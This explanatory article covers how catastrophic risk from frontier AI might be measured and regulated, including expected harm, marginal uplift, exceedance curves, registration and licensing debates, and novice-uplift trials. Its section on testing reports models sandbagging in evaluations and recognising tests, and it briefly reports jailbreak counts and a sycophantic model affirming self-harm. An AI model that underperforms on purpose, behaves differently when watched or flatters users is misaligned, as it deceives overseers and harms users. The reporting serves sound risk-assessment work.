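# Measuring catastrophic risk from AI: why regulators have no standard metric, and what has been proposed

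## What would a measure of catastrophic AI risk have to measure?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that an AI system contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are at or near the most capable of their time, because people can use the same model to write software, plan experiments or break into computers. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have begun to create legal duties tied to this risk. Such duties are easier to apply if someone can measure the risk from a given model, but in 2023 Neel Guha and ten co-authors, most of them at Stanford, observed that machine-learning research had no agreed way to do that.

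In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a dangerous thing, the chance that something goes wrong, or the damage if it does. A measure has to distinguish between these meanings. For example, suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and a criminal group wants to break into a hospital chain's computer network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. While the records are locked, ambulances have to go elsewhere, operations start late and some patients may die.

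### Hazard, probability and severity

A hazard is a source of danger, in this case the model's ability to find a weakness in the hospitals' software and write code that exploits it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding text of modern risk analysis, explains the difference between hazard and risk using the example of an ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than on a large liner, because the liner is a safeguard. A hospital's safeguards are offline backups, a competent security team and staff who can work from paper for a week. Hospitals with different safeguards can therefore face very different risks from the same model.

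Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes a similar distinction for industrial sites in *COMAH Safety Reports*, where identical installations in different surroundings have the same hazard but different consequences. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A higher score on a hacking test does not translate directly into more harm, because the harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

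Probability is the chance that a stated event happens in a stated period, and the choice of event can change the answer completely. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that harm can look very unlikely per interaction with an AI system but quite likely per year. Suppose one conversation in a hundred million gives decisive help to someone attacking a hospital. The probability per conversation is negligible, but if users hold a billion conversations in a year, about ten will give such help, and at least one almost certainly will.

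Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, given what one knows. Ordinary ransom attacks on hospitals happen often enough to count. Nobody can count AI-assisted attacks that kill ten thousand people, so any estimate of their likelihood is a degree of confidence, even if it is stated precisely.

Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. It might be measured in deaths, injuries, dollars or days without an emergency department, and adding these together requires putting a price on a life. A measure of severity also has to specify which harms count, such as whether to include a patient who dies in an ambulance diverted to a more distant hospital. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests starting from the legal "but for" test of causation, under which a harm counts if it would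 not have occurred without the model. Because that test includes a very large number of remote contributions, the paper adds that a rule might count only harms that stem directly from the development, release or use of the system.

### Expected harm and marginal risk

Expected harm combines probability and severity. It is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all the outcomes, usually per year. For criminal misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as a product of three terms for each type of attack:

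expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals make 200 serious attempts to attack hospitals a year without the new model. If 5% succeed and each success does $20 million of damage, that makes ten successes and $200 million of damage a year. With the model, more people can try and they try more skilfully, so there are 300 attempts and 8% succeed, which makes 24 successes and $480 million of damage a year.

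The difference, $280 million, is the marginal risk, which is what a model adds to the risk from what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is also called uplift when it concerns help to an attacker. Some companies state the level of risk they will accept in these terms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It seems fair to judge a developer this way, since it should not answer for ransom attacks that would have happened without its model. Koessler and colleagues prefer this measure wherever AI worsens an existing danger, but they want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

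Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI or the current world, where criminals already have rival models and the developer's own earlier ones. If those models have already raised the yearly damage to $450 million, the new one adds only $30 million. The marginal risk is then almost nine-tenths lower than against a world without AI, even though the model and the hospitals are the same. A baseline that moves with every release also makes gradual growth hard to see. Ten releases that each add 10% to the damage multiply it by about 2.6, but none would exceed a limit of 15% per release. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers may include in the baseline the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

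### Why one number is not enough

Now take two models and count only deaths. The first creates a 1-in-10 chance each year of an attack that kills 100 people. The second creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000. The expected harm is the same:

1/10 × 100 = 10 deaths a year

1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year

*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and by that definition the two models are equally risky. A regulator may well treat them differently. The smaller attack has about a 65% chance of happening at least once in ten years, so officials will probably get to investigate one and tighten the rules. The larger attack has about a 1% chance of happening in the same period. Officials could learn almost nothing about it from a decade without an attack, and it would overwhelm every emergency service within reach. For this reason, Kaplan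 and Garrick thought the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

Safety regulators in other industries have written the difference into their criteria. The Netherlands uses a reference line for major industrial sites, set out in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook. Under it, the yearly probability of an accident with *n* or more deaths should not exceed 10⁻³/*n*². The limit is one in ten million for 100 deaths and one in a hundred billion for 10,000 deaths. The first invented model exceeds the line by a factor of a million and the second by a factor of a hundred million. If the formula used *n* instead of *n*², both would exceed it by the same factor. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found European practice converging on the same rule,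 in which the tolerated probability drops a hundredfold when the consequences are ten times bigger.

One can object that a thousand people killed separately matter as much as a thousand killed together. TU Delft calls a line that follows this principle "risk neutral" and attributes steeper lines to the public's aversion to large accidents. Choosing between them is a value judgment that arithmetic cannot settle, but a regulator who receives only the product, ten deaths a year, lacks the information to make it. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same problem in European law. If expected harm alone determined the risk class, they argue, an extremely severe but improbable harm could be classed as minimal risk. They read the EU's AI Act as putting severity first and probability second.

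An exceedance curve gives a fuller answer. For each level of harm, it shows the probability that the harm in a year will be at least that large. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds one from two possible accidents, and the same method works for the two attacks. If a single model creates both dangers, and at most one of the attacks can happen in a year, the curve is the running total of the outcomes' probabilities, from the most severe outcome to the least.

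| Deaths in a year | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 10.1% |
| 101 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,001 | 0 |

The expected harm of the two attacks together is the area under this curve, which is 100 × 0.101 + 9,900 × 0.001, or 20 deaths a year. Many other curves have the same area, so the expected harm alone doesn't determine the curve.

A law that defines catastrophe by a number of deaths sets one point on the curve. In this model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10.1% if the threshold is 50 deaths and 0.1% if it is 1,000. Recent work on AI aims for estimates of this form. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) seeks results that give the percentage chance that cyber damage will exceed a certain dollar amount in a year.

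A single curve doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so Kaplan and Garrick called for a family of curves. They also added an "other" category to every list of scenarios, to cover accidents nobody has thought of, and wanted analysts to give it a probability like the rest. This category may be large for a general-purpose model, because people can use the model in ways its developer never imagined.

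### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Governments and companies can set thresholds for AI models in terms of compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold is something a model can do that triggers safeguards, such as breaking into a well-defended hospital network without human help. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, or on expected harm. For example, a rule might prohibit releasing a model if the release would add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a hospital attack that kills over 100 people.

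### What a number could do in law

A number in a statute can serve four purposes, and a number that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Regulators can use a measure to decide which models the law covers. A rough figure is enough if it is easy to calculate and available early, ideally before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend compute as an initial filter. The developer of a harmless model caught by the filter has some extra paperwork and testing to do, but other rules have to catch any dangerous model that the filter misses.

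A measure can trigger a duty when a model crosses a threshold. The developer of the hospital model, for example, might then have to notify a regulator, pay for outside testing or hold back the release. The measure therefore has to be accurate for that model at that time, since a false alarm may delay a useful product and a missed danger may let the criminals get the model.

A risk threshold can itself be the legal standard, so that a developer complies by keeping its estimated risk below the threshold. American aviation guidance works this way, stating that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Under such a standard for AI, an error in the risk estimate can change who is found to have broken the law. Koessler and colleagues warn that checking compliance takes a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators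 may have to produce their own estimates.

A regulator can also set a price, in the form of damages, an insurance premium or a tax. To do that, it needs the curve, with damage measured in money. If each death costs an insurer $5 million, both invented models in the earlier comparison have an expected cost of $50 million a year. An insurer with $1 billion in reserve can pay for the attack that kills 100 people, which costs $500 million. It cannot pay for the one that kills 10,000, which costs $50 billion, whatever premium it has been charging. Economists have derived taxes and regulations that depend on levels of damage, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) asks how anyone would estimate the damage from AI catastrophes in general.

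### What makes a measure usable

A regulator needs a measure that is defined, repeatable, checkable by outsiders and hard to game.

A defined measure has a unit, a period and a list of the events that count. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, sets its cyber threshold at "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Additional expected harm is the right kind of quantity, but the framework gives no figure for "sufficient" or "severe". The list of events matters just as much. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast) and now have a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The rule can look three times laxer, but it hardly changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

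A measure is repeatable if two competent teams that examine the same model get roughly the same answer. AI risk estimates are not yet repeatable. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to represent the path from a model to a harm, and that when groups model the same scenario with different structures, even their results are hard to compare.

Outsiders must be able to check the result. Sixteen AI companies accepted this in principle at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their commitments, reproduced in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But Anterola and colleagues found that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to assess this. Training compute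 is easier to check, because the firms that rent out the computers can confirm how much a developer used without learning its trade secrets.

A measure should be hard to game because developers benefit from a low figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this problem "risk hacking". In their example, a company defines probability as observed frequency, then collects as little data as it can. It observes no harm, so it calculates the probability, and therefore the risk, as zero. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues propose dividing the estimate among separate assessors, some from outside the company. Each would judge a single step of an attack, so that no one person could steer the overall estimate.

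Whatever its other strengths, a measure is of little use unless it tracks harm, and the candidates that track harm more closely are harder to verify. Anyone with the records can count the operations in a training run, but that count shows very little about what will happen to a hospital. Regulators want an estimate of deaths from hospital attacks, but two careful teams could currently produce very different estimates, with no accepted way to tell which was right.

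## What did the 2023 legal analysis by Guha and colleagues say was missing?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) remarks that machine learning has no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. The remark is part of a much broader assessment of four ways the United States might regulate AI: requiring developers to disclose information to the public, register their models with the government, obtain a licence or submit to audits. The lawyers and computer scientists who wrote the article circulated a draft in late 2023 and published the final text in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024.

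The paper's title uses the term "alignment problem", which usually means the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Guha and colleagues think regulation has a similar difficulty, because a rule can miss the harm that prompted it or damage something else people value.

### Can anyone comply, and would it help?

They ask whether developers and officials could carry out each proposal, and whether the harm would fall if they did.

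A proposal is technically feasible if engineers have an agreed way to do what it demands. Sometimes the technology doesn't exist. Several proposals would have developers put a hidden watermark in AI output, for example, but experts dispute whether this can work reliably for text. Experts may also disagree about what the goal means. "Fairness" has several mathematical definitions, and a system can't always satisfy them all. In other cases, a method achieves one goal at the expense of another, as when stronger privacy protection makes discrimination harder to reduce. Catastrophic risk is closest to the fairness case, since the complaint is that researchers have not settled on a standard.

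Institutional feasibility depends on whether the government has the staff, expertise and authority to run the scheme. Fewer than 1% of people with new doctorates in AI took government jobs in 2022. At least eight federal agencies already regulate some use of AI. Guha and colleagues also point to medical research, where the sponsors of clinical trials must post their results in a federal database. One study found that almost 55% of a sample of trials had broken the reporting rules, but officials had avoided imposing fines, which could run to thousands of dollars a day. A registry of AI models could fail in the same way even if it had perfect criteria for which models to include.

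A rule can be feasible and still not fit the harm it is meant to prevent. Guha and colleagues call this "vertical misalignment", or regulatory mismatch. Their main example is limiting large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to prevent biological attacks. Such a limit may achieve little if the weak point is a laboratory that will make dangerous material for anyone who pays.

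"Horizontal misalignment", or value conflict, means that the goals of regulation work against each other. American privacy law requires federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can. When a presidential order required the agencies to check their programmes for racial disparities, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work. With catastrophic risk, the conflict is often between control and openness. A strict licence might keep a dangerous model out of circulation but also exclude the independent researchers who would have found its flaws.

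### Why registration needs a measure

In their discussion of registration (p. 1512), Guha and colleagues argue that developers have to know whether they must register a model, and regulators have to be able to spot developers who should have registered and didn't. If the criterion is a matter of opinion, officials will enforce it inconsistently.

Proposals at the time used different criteria for which models should be registered: any "sophisticated general-purpose" model, any model more advanced than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best), any model above a certain size, or any model that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Another approach was to register models with capabilities that might lead to catastrophic harm. This criterion is the closest to what worries people, but Guha and colleagues find it "far from clear" how a regulator could apply it. They write that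 machine-learning research has not developed "agreed-upon standards for how to quantify properties like catastrophic ...".

Even if a regulator devises its own test, the result may not stay accurate, because a model's capabilities can grow after release. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), find better ways to word their requests, or connect it to other software. A regulator might find in March that a model is below the threshold, then discover in June that a new prompting technique puts the same model above it.

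Size is much easier to measure. A regulator could count a model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, or the arithmetic operations used to train it. But these are only proxies for capability, and Guha and colleagues expected them to become outdated quickly because researchers were already building smaller models with the abilities of large ones. Regulators would have to keep lowering any size threshold, and the rules would cover more models each time. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosted more than 120,000 models.

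The article's direct evidence for this is fairly thin. It cites Alpaca, a small instruction-following model from Stanford, and a commentary arguing that Google and OpenAI had no lasting advantage over open-source developers. Neither is a study of dangerous capabilities. Earlier, the article gives a better example, a drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. It was not a large language model, so no size threshold for chatbots would have caught it. Such gaps matter less if compute is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose.

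That leaves benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers train their models on much of the public web, so a model may have already seen the questions and look more capable than it is. A harmless model could then end up on the register. A developer who wants to avoid registration could also adjust a model so that it fails the test but keeps the ability. The chipmaker Nvidia did something similar with hardware when the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, designing a slower chip that fell below the limit. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues add in a short policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), that a developer could build several models below a compute threshold and combine their outputs.

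### How much weight the sentence can bear

The sentence about catastrophic risk has no footnote. The sentence before it cites *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), in which Toby Shevlane and co-authors argue for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The passage doesn't discuss expert probability estimates, the accident analysis used in nuclear engineering, or calculations of expected harm. It is a brief observation in support of a point about registration, and citing it as the result of a survey of risk measurement would overstate it. Still, Guha and colleagues had relevant expertise; Guha, for instance, had led the construction of a benchmark for legal reasoning in language models.

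The sentence is best read as a description of the field in late 2023, although it was published again in December 2024. Guha and colleagues' 2023 draft has the same sentence, with "hasn't" instead of "has not". The argument about registration, the recommendations and the appendix also barely changed. Guha and colleagues did update some facts elsewhere. They changed the number of AI medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from "over 500" to 950. They also changed 2024 to 2025 in a footnote asking whether open models or laboratories able to make pathogens would multiply faster by that year. The sentence's reappearance doesn't show that anyone had searched again and found nothing.

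The wording is also a problem. "Properties like catastrophic risk" suggests that risk belongs to a model as its size does, when it also depends on attackers and safeguards. A registry can work without information about either if there is a tolerable test of capability, which is easier for researchers to produce than a measure of risk. If researchers merely agreed on such a test, the argument about registration would be much weaker. It would still hold if someone invented a good measure of risk that was too slow or too expensive to apply to every model.

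### Licensing a product with no fixed use

Licensing makes the gap more serious, because officials have to decide in advance whether a company may release a model, or even build it. Tests before release work best when they resemble the way people will use the product, as a crash test imitates common kinds of road accident. Developers train foundation models such as GPT-4 on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. Because these models have no fixed use, regulators don't know which situations to test.

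The FDA's 950 approvals show that the government can license AI products with a narrow medical purpose. Even for these products, updates are a problem, because a device that changes after approval may no longer match the one the agency examined. The FDA has begun to explore approving some planned updates in advance, but not updates that extend a device to a different group of patients. Developers update general-purpose models often, and people keep using them in new settings. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be to require a new licence, but they don't have an answer.

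This objection is weaker for catastrophic risk than for safety in general. An examiner worried about mass casualties can concentrate on a few abilities, such as help with pathogens or cyberattacks, and skip others, such as legal advice or poetry. Shevlane and co-authors propose roughly this. But the examiner still has to decide how much ability is too much, and there is no agreed standard for that.

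### Auditing without a standard

An audit compares a company's conduct with a standard. American financial auditors have two sets of standards, one for how companies report their finances and another for how auditors check those reports. AI developers and auditors have no agreed-upon equivalent.

New York City ran into this problem with a law requiring employers who use AI in hiring to have an independent auditor check the software for bias. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice after receiving many public comments and questions about what an audit had to include. In its final rule, published that April, the city settled on an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. People still disagreed about other details, such as how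 to label the data.

Catastrophic risk is much harder to audit than hiring, because an auditor can count thousands of hiring decisions but has no catastrophes to count. Still, the city wrote a ratio into its rule before researchers had agreed on what fairness means. A legislature could do the same with a test of dangerous capabilities, if it accepted that the test might track the harm poorly.

Reaching a consensus could take a long time. The US government began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and its first standard on fingerprint ridges came out in 1986. International standards bodies have been working on AI since 2017. Even with standards, auditors may disagree. In a study of health inspections, inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Companies can also make outside checks harder. HireVue, which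 sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit but let people read the audit only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

### ChatGPT and Wikipedia on bioweapons

The article comes closest to measuring a catastrophic risk in its appendix, which responds to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Emily Soice and co-authors described in 2023. Students with no scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and co-authors concluded that language models would make such viruses widely accessible, and their study received a lot of press attention.

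Guha and colleagues compared some of these results with Wikipedia passages on identifying viruses, obtaining samples and acquiring materials. The Wikipedia passages named the same four viruses and touched on similar topics for the other two subjects. From this they argue that the marginal risk from language models is "still unclear". The comparison does show that a chatbot's ability to list dangerous viruses is poor evidence of uplift, since anyone can find the same list on Wikipedia.

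The appendix can't show that uplift is small. Its chatbot column comes from the MIT study, with no new testing. Some of the Wikipedia passages match that column only loosely. Under materials, the chatbots gave practical information about suppliers, while the Wikipedia passages discuss export controls and synthetic biology in general terms. The MIT study also reported that the chatbots found detailed protocols and explained how to troubleshoot them, and the appendix has no matching Wikipedia passage. More importantly, neither the MIT study nor the appendix compared people who had a chatbot with similar people who didn't, as later uplift trials have done. Both also describe the chatbots of 2023, so they are weak evidence about what later models can do.

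### The case for regulating first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and co-authors from several companies, universities and research institutes, is the article's example of a proposal that depends on dangerous capabilities. It argues for acting early because dangerous capabilities can appear in a new model unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and the capabilities can spread quickly if others copy or steal the model. If this is right, a government that waits for a good metric may get it too late.

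Anderljung and co-authors don't assume that the measure exists. They want a process for setting standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are building, and a way to enforce the standards. For models whose risks exceed "a high threshold of severity", they suggest requiring a licence for wide deployment. They also consider requiring a licence to develop such models, with conditions that could include protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. On this view, the lack of a standard is a reason to start, because regulators will never learn enough to write one if they can't see inside the companies.

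Guha and colleagues reply that early rules can also do harm. A licence that only large companies can afford would reduce competition, and some of the companies asking for licensing may want that. A poorly chosen threshold could also miss the dangerous models while burdening open research that makes models safer.

The two sides are closer on registration than this suggests. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the article, had also co-written a proposal for a national registry of large models in July 2023. In their brief, Guha and colleagues describe "lightweight registration" as a useful complement to incident reports. A crude criterion is enough for a register of that kind. The two sides disagree mainly about licensing, and specifically about whether delay or error would do more harm. The answer depends partly on how large the risk is, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

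### What the authors recommend

Guha and colleagues advise asking first whether a harm needs a rule about AI at all. For bioweapons, they would look at the laboratories that can make pathogens and the companies that supply those laboratories. That way, officials don't need to know how much risk a given model adds. This approach works less well for the attack on the hospital chain, because the criminals need no special materials that a government could control.

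They also advise against creating a single new agency for AI, which would have to take over or duplicate the work of existing ones. They add that Congress should not assume engineers can turn words such as "dangerous" or "fair" into neutral technical standards. If Congress leaves such words vague, companies and officials will make the difficult choices instead.

Guha and colleagues want audits to be done by outside auditors who are independent of the companies they examine and supervised by the government. Their model is the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. In randomised trials of environmental audits, auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds rather than by the company. Independence would make auditors' findings easier to trust, but auditors would still need to know what to measure.

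They mainly propose a system for reporting adverse events, like the FDA's for medicines. Developers and others would report harm or alarming behaviour by AI systems, and regulators would look for patterns. The system needs relatively little money or expertise, and it would begin to replace guesses with counts. It suits harms that happen often, such as wrong diagnoses by medical software. For catastrophes, it would have to rely on near misses, and the brief suggests reporting cases in which a model generates biological pathogens. Such reports could reveal dangers that only developers now know about. But regulators would need a model of how near misses lead to a pandemic before they could work out how much a hundred of them should raise the estimated chance of one.

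## Why has no standard measure been agreed?

There are six obstacles to a standard measure. One is that there are almost no AI catastrophes to count, so regulators would have to rely on near misses. Better data could reduce some of the obstacles, but no amount of data would remove the others.

### Almost no events to count

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there has been no known AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people. A short calculation shows how little this rules out. Assume that such attacks happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then:

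e^(−λT)

Statisticians exclude a rate at 95% confidence if it would give such a quiet record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't exclude makes that chance exactly 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

Four years without an attack rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one attack every 16 months. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an attack. The British nuclear industry sets a similarly strict limit, treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

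Four years is also too short to tell a dangerous model from a much safer one. If a model creates a 1-in-10 chance of an attack each year, there is still a 66% chance of no attack in four years. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the figure is 99.6%. A regulator who initially thought these two levels of risk equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 40% after four years without an attack.

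Counting conversations instead of years doesn't give a tighter limit on the rate of attacks. If users held a billion conversations in each of the four years, the record excludes rates above 0.75 attacks per billion conversations, which is again 0.75 a year.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but developers keep replacing their models. The record of a model released three months ago excludes only rates above 12 a year. The records of older models are relevant only if the new one is about as dangerous as they are, which is what the regulator wants to find out.

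Smaller incidents are more common, and several public databases collect them. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. The databases show what can go wrong, but counting their entries per year would not give a reliable estimate of how often incidents happen.

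### An incomplete list of disasters

An estimate of total risk includes only the scenarios that the analysts thought of. Two teams with different lists of scenarios will therefore report different totals for the same model, even if they agree about every scenario on both lists. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is a reminder that some scenarios are missing, but analysts still have to guess its probability.

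Engineers have methods for finding scenarios. In a hazard and operability study of a chemical plant, for example, they examine each part and ask what would happen if a pipe had no flow, or more or less flow than the designers intended. This works because the designers specified how the plant should operate. A general-purpose model has no comparable specification, and Ziosi and colleagues note that such models strain methods developed for bounded, predictable systems. Researchers have also published long catalogues of AI risks, but a catalogue can look more complete than it is.

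Some harms have come to light only after release. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that its model GPT-4o had become sycophantic enough to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites this case and a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported it. Researchers have proposed ways to generate unanticipated scenarios in advance, but nobody can check how many these methods miss.

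### Attackers and defenders adapt

Unlike a faulty valve in a power station, criminals respond to a fix by looking for another way in. If analysts treat a hospital's defences as independent barriers and multiply the chances of getting past each one, they may badly underestimate the risk, because an attacker who meets one barrier can look for a way around all of them.

Defenders adapt too, which can make the marginal risk negative. In the invented hospital example, the new model raised attempts to 300 a year and successes from ten to 24. If the hospitals use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, and the success rate falls to 3%, there will be nine successes a year, one fewer than without the model. The result depends on how quickly the hospitals install the repairs, which no test of the model can measure.

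Casper and Mindermann report that new AI models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Each discovery helps whoever acts on it first, and it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more in cybersecurity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Estimates of how well developers' safeguards work also go out of date, as people learn to evade the safeguards and developers improve them. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

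### Risk depends on more than the model

A developer can offer a model through a website, where it can filter requests and close suspicious accounts. It can also publish the model's weights so that anyone can download the model. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, but criminals can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, and the developer can't recall it.

The risk a model adds also depends on other developers' models. Attackers can combine several models, which makes it hard to say how much of the risk belongs to each. Or suppose criminals can choose between two equally capable models. If either disappeared, they would use the other, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together may account for hundreds of millions of dollars of damage.

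How a company responds to a warning also affects the risk. Casper and Mindermann observe that a developer that discovers worrying behaviour might act on it quickly, or play it down to focus on other priorities. Audits of how well companies handle such warnings are uncommon. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover less systematically how people will get access to it and what it will be connected to.

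### Test results depend on the testers

A test of a dangerous ability records what a model did for particular testers, with the time and tools they had. Testers may give the model fewer attempts, less computing time or worse software than later users will. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the score. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested with the wrong approach. For this reason, Casper and Mindermann say that the worst behaviour seen in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

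Models may also behave differently when tested. In experiments, some have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call "sandbagging". When the testing company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended. Testers can try to remove the clues that reveal a test, but it isn't clear how well this will work on more capable models.

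Even an accurate benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

AI developers often report the risks they could not rule out. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The precaution was sensible, but a risk that cannot be ruled out could have a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

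### Deaths, dollars and loss of control

The harms from AI include deaths, financial losses, violations of rights and the erosion of public trust. To add them up, someone has to set an exchange rate, and the choice can decide which of two models looks more dangerous. In this invented example, the figures are expected harm per year:

| | Deaths | Other damage | Total at $5 million per death | Total at $10 million per death |
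|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | $100 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| Model B | 2 | $160 million | $170 million | $180 million |

Model B is worse if a life is given the lower value, and model A is worse if it is given the higher one, even though nobody disagrees about the facts.

Loss of control is even harder to measure. It means that AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. This might happen suddenly, or AI systems might gradually gain economic and political influence until people could no longer take it back. In the gradual case, there might be no specific date of harm and no deaths to count. And if human extinction is a possible outcome, even a tiny probability of it can dominate the calculation.

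One response is to report each kind of harm separately. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk standards don't require a single number. But a regulator still has to decide whether to allow a model that is safer than its rivals in one respect and more dangerous in another. Some industries let a reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues say that for AI it is not even clear whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable.

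### What trials with novices have measured

The nearest thing to a direct measurement is a randomised trial of uplift, in which some participants get AI models and others don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

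Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

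Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had completed the sequence, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

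The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect on novices' success, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of many hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants, who had science backgrounds and could program, to work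 either with or without AI. The other ten, who had no science background, alternated between the two.

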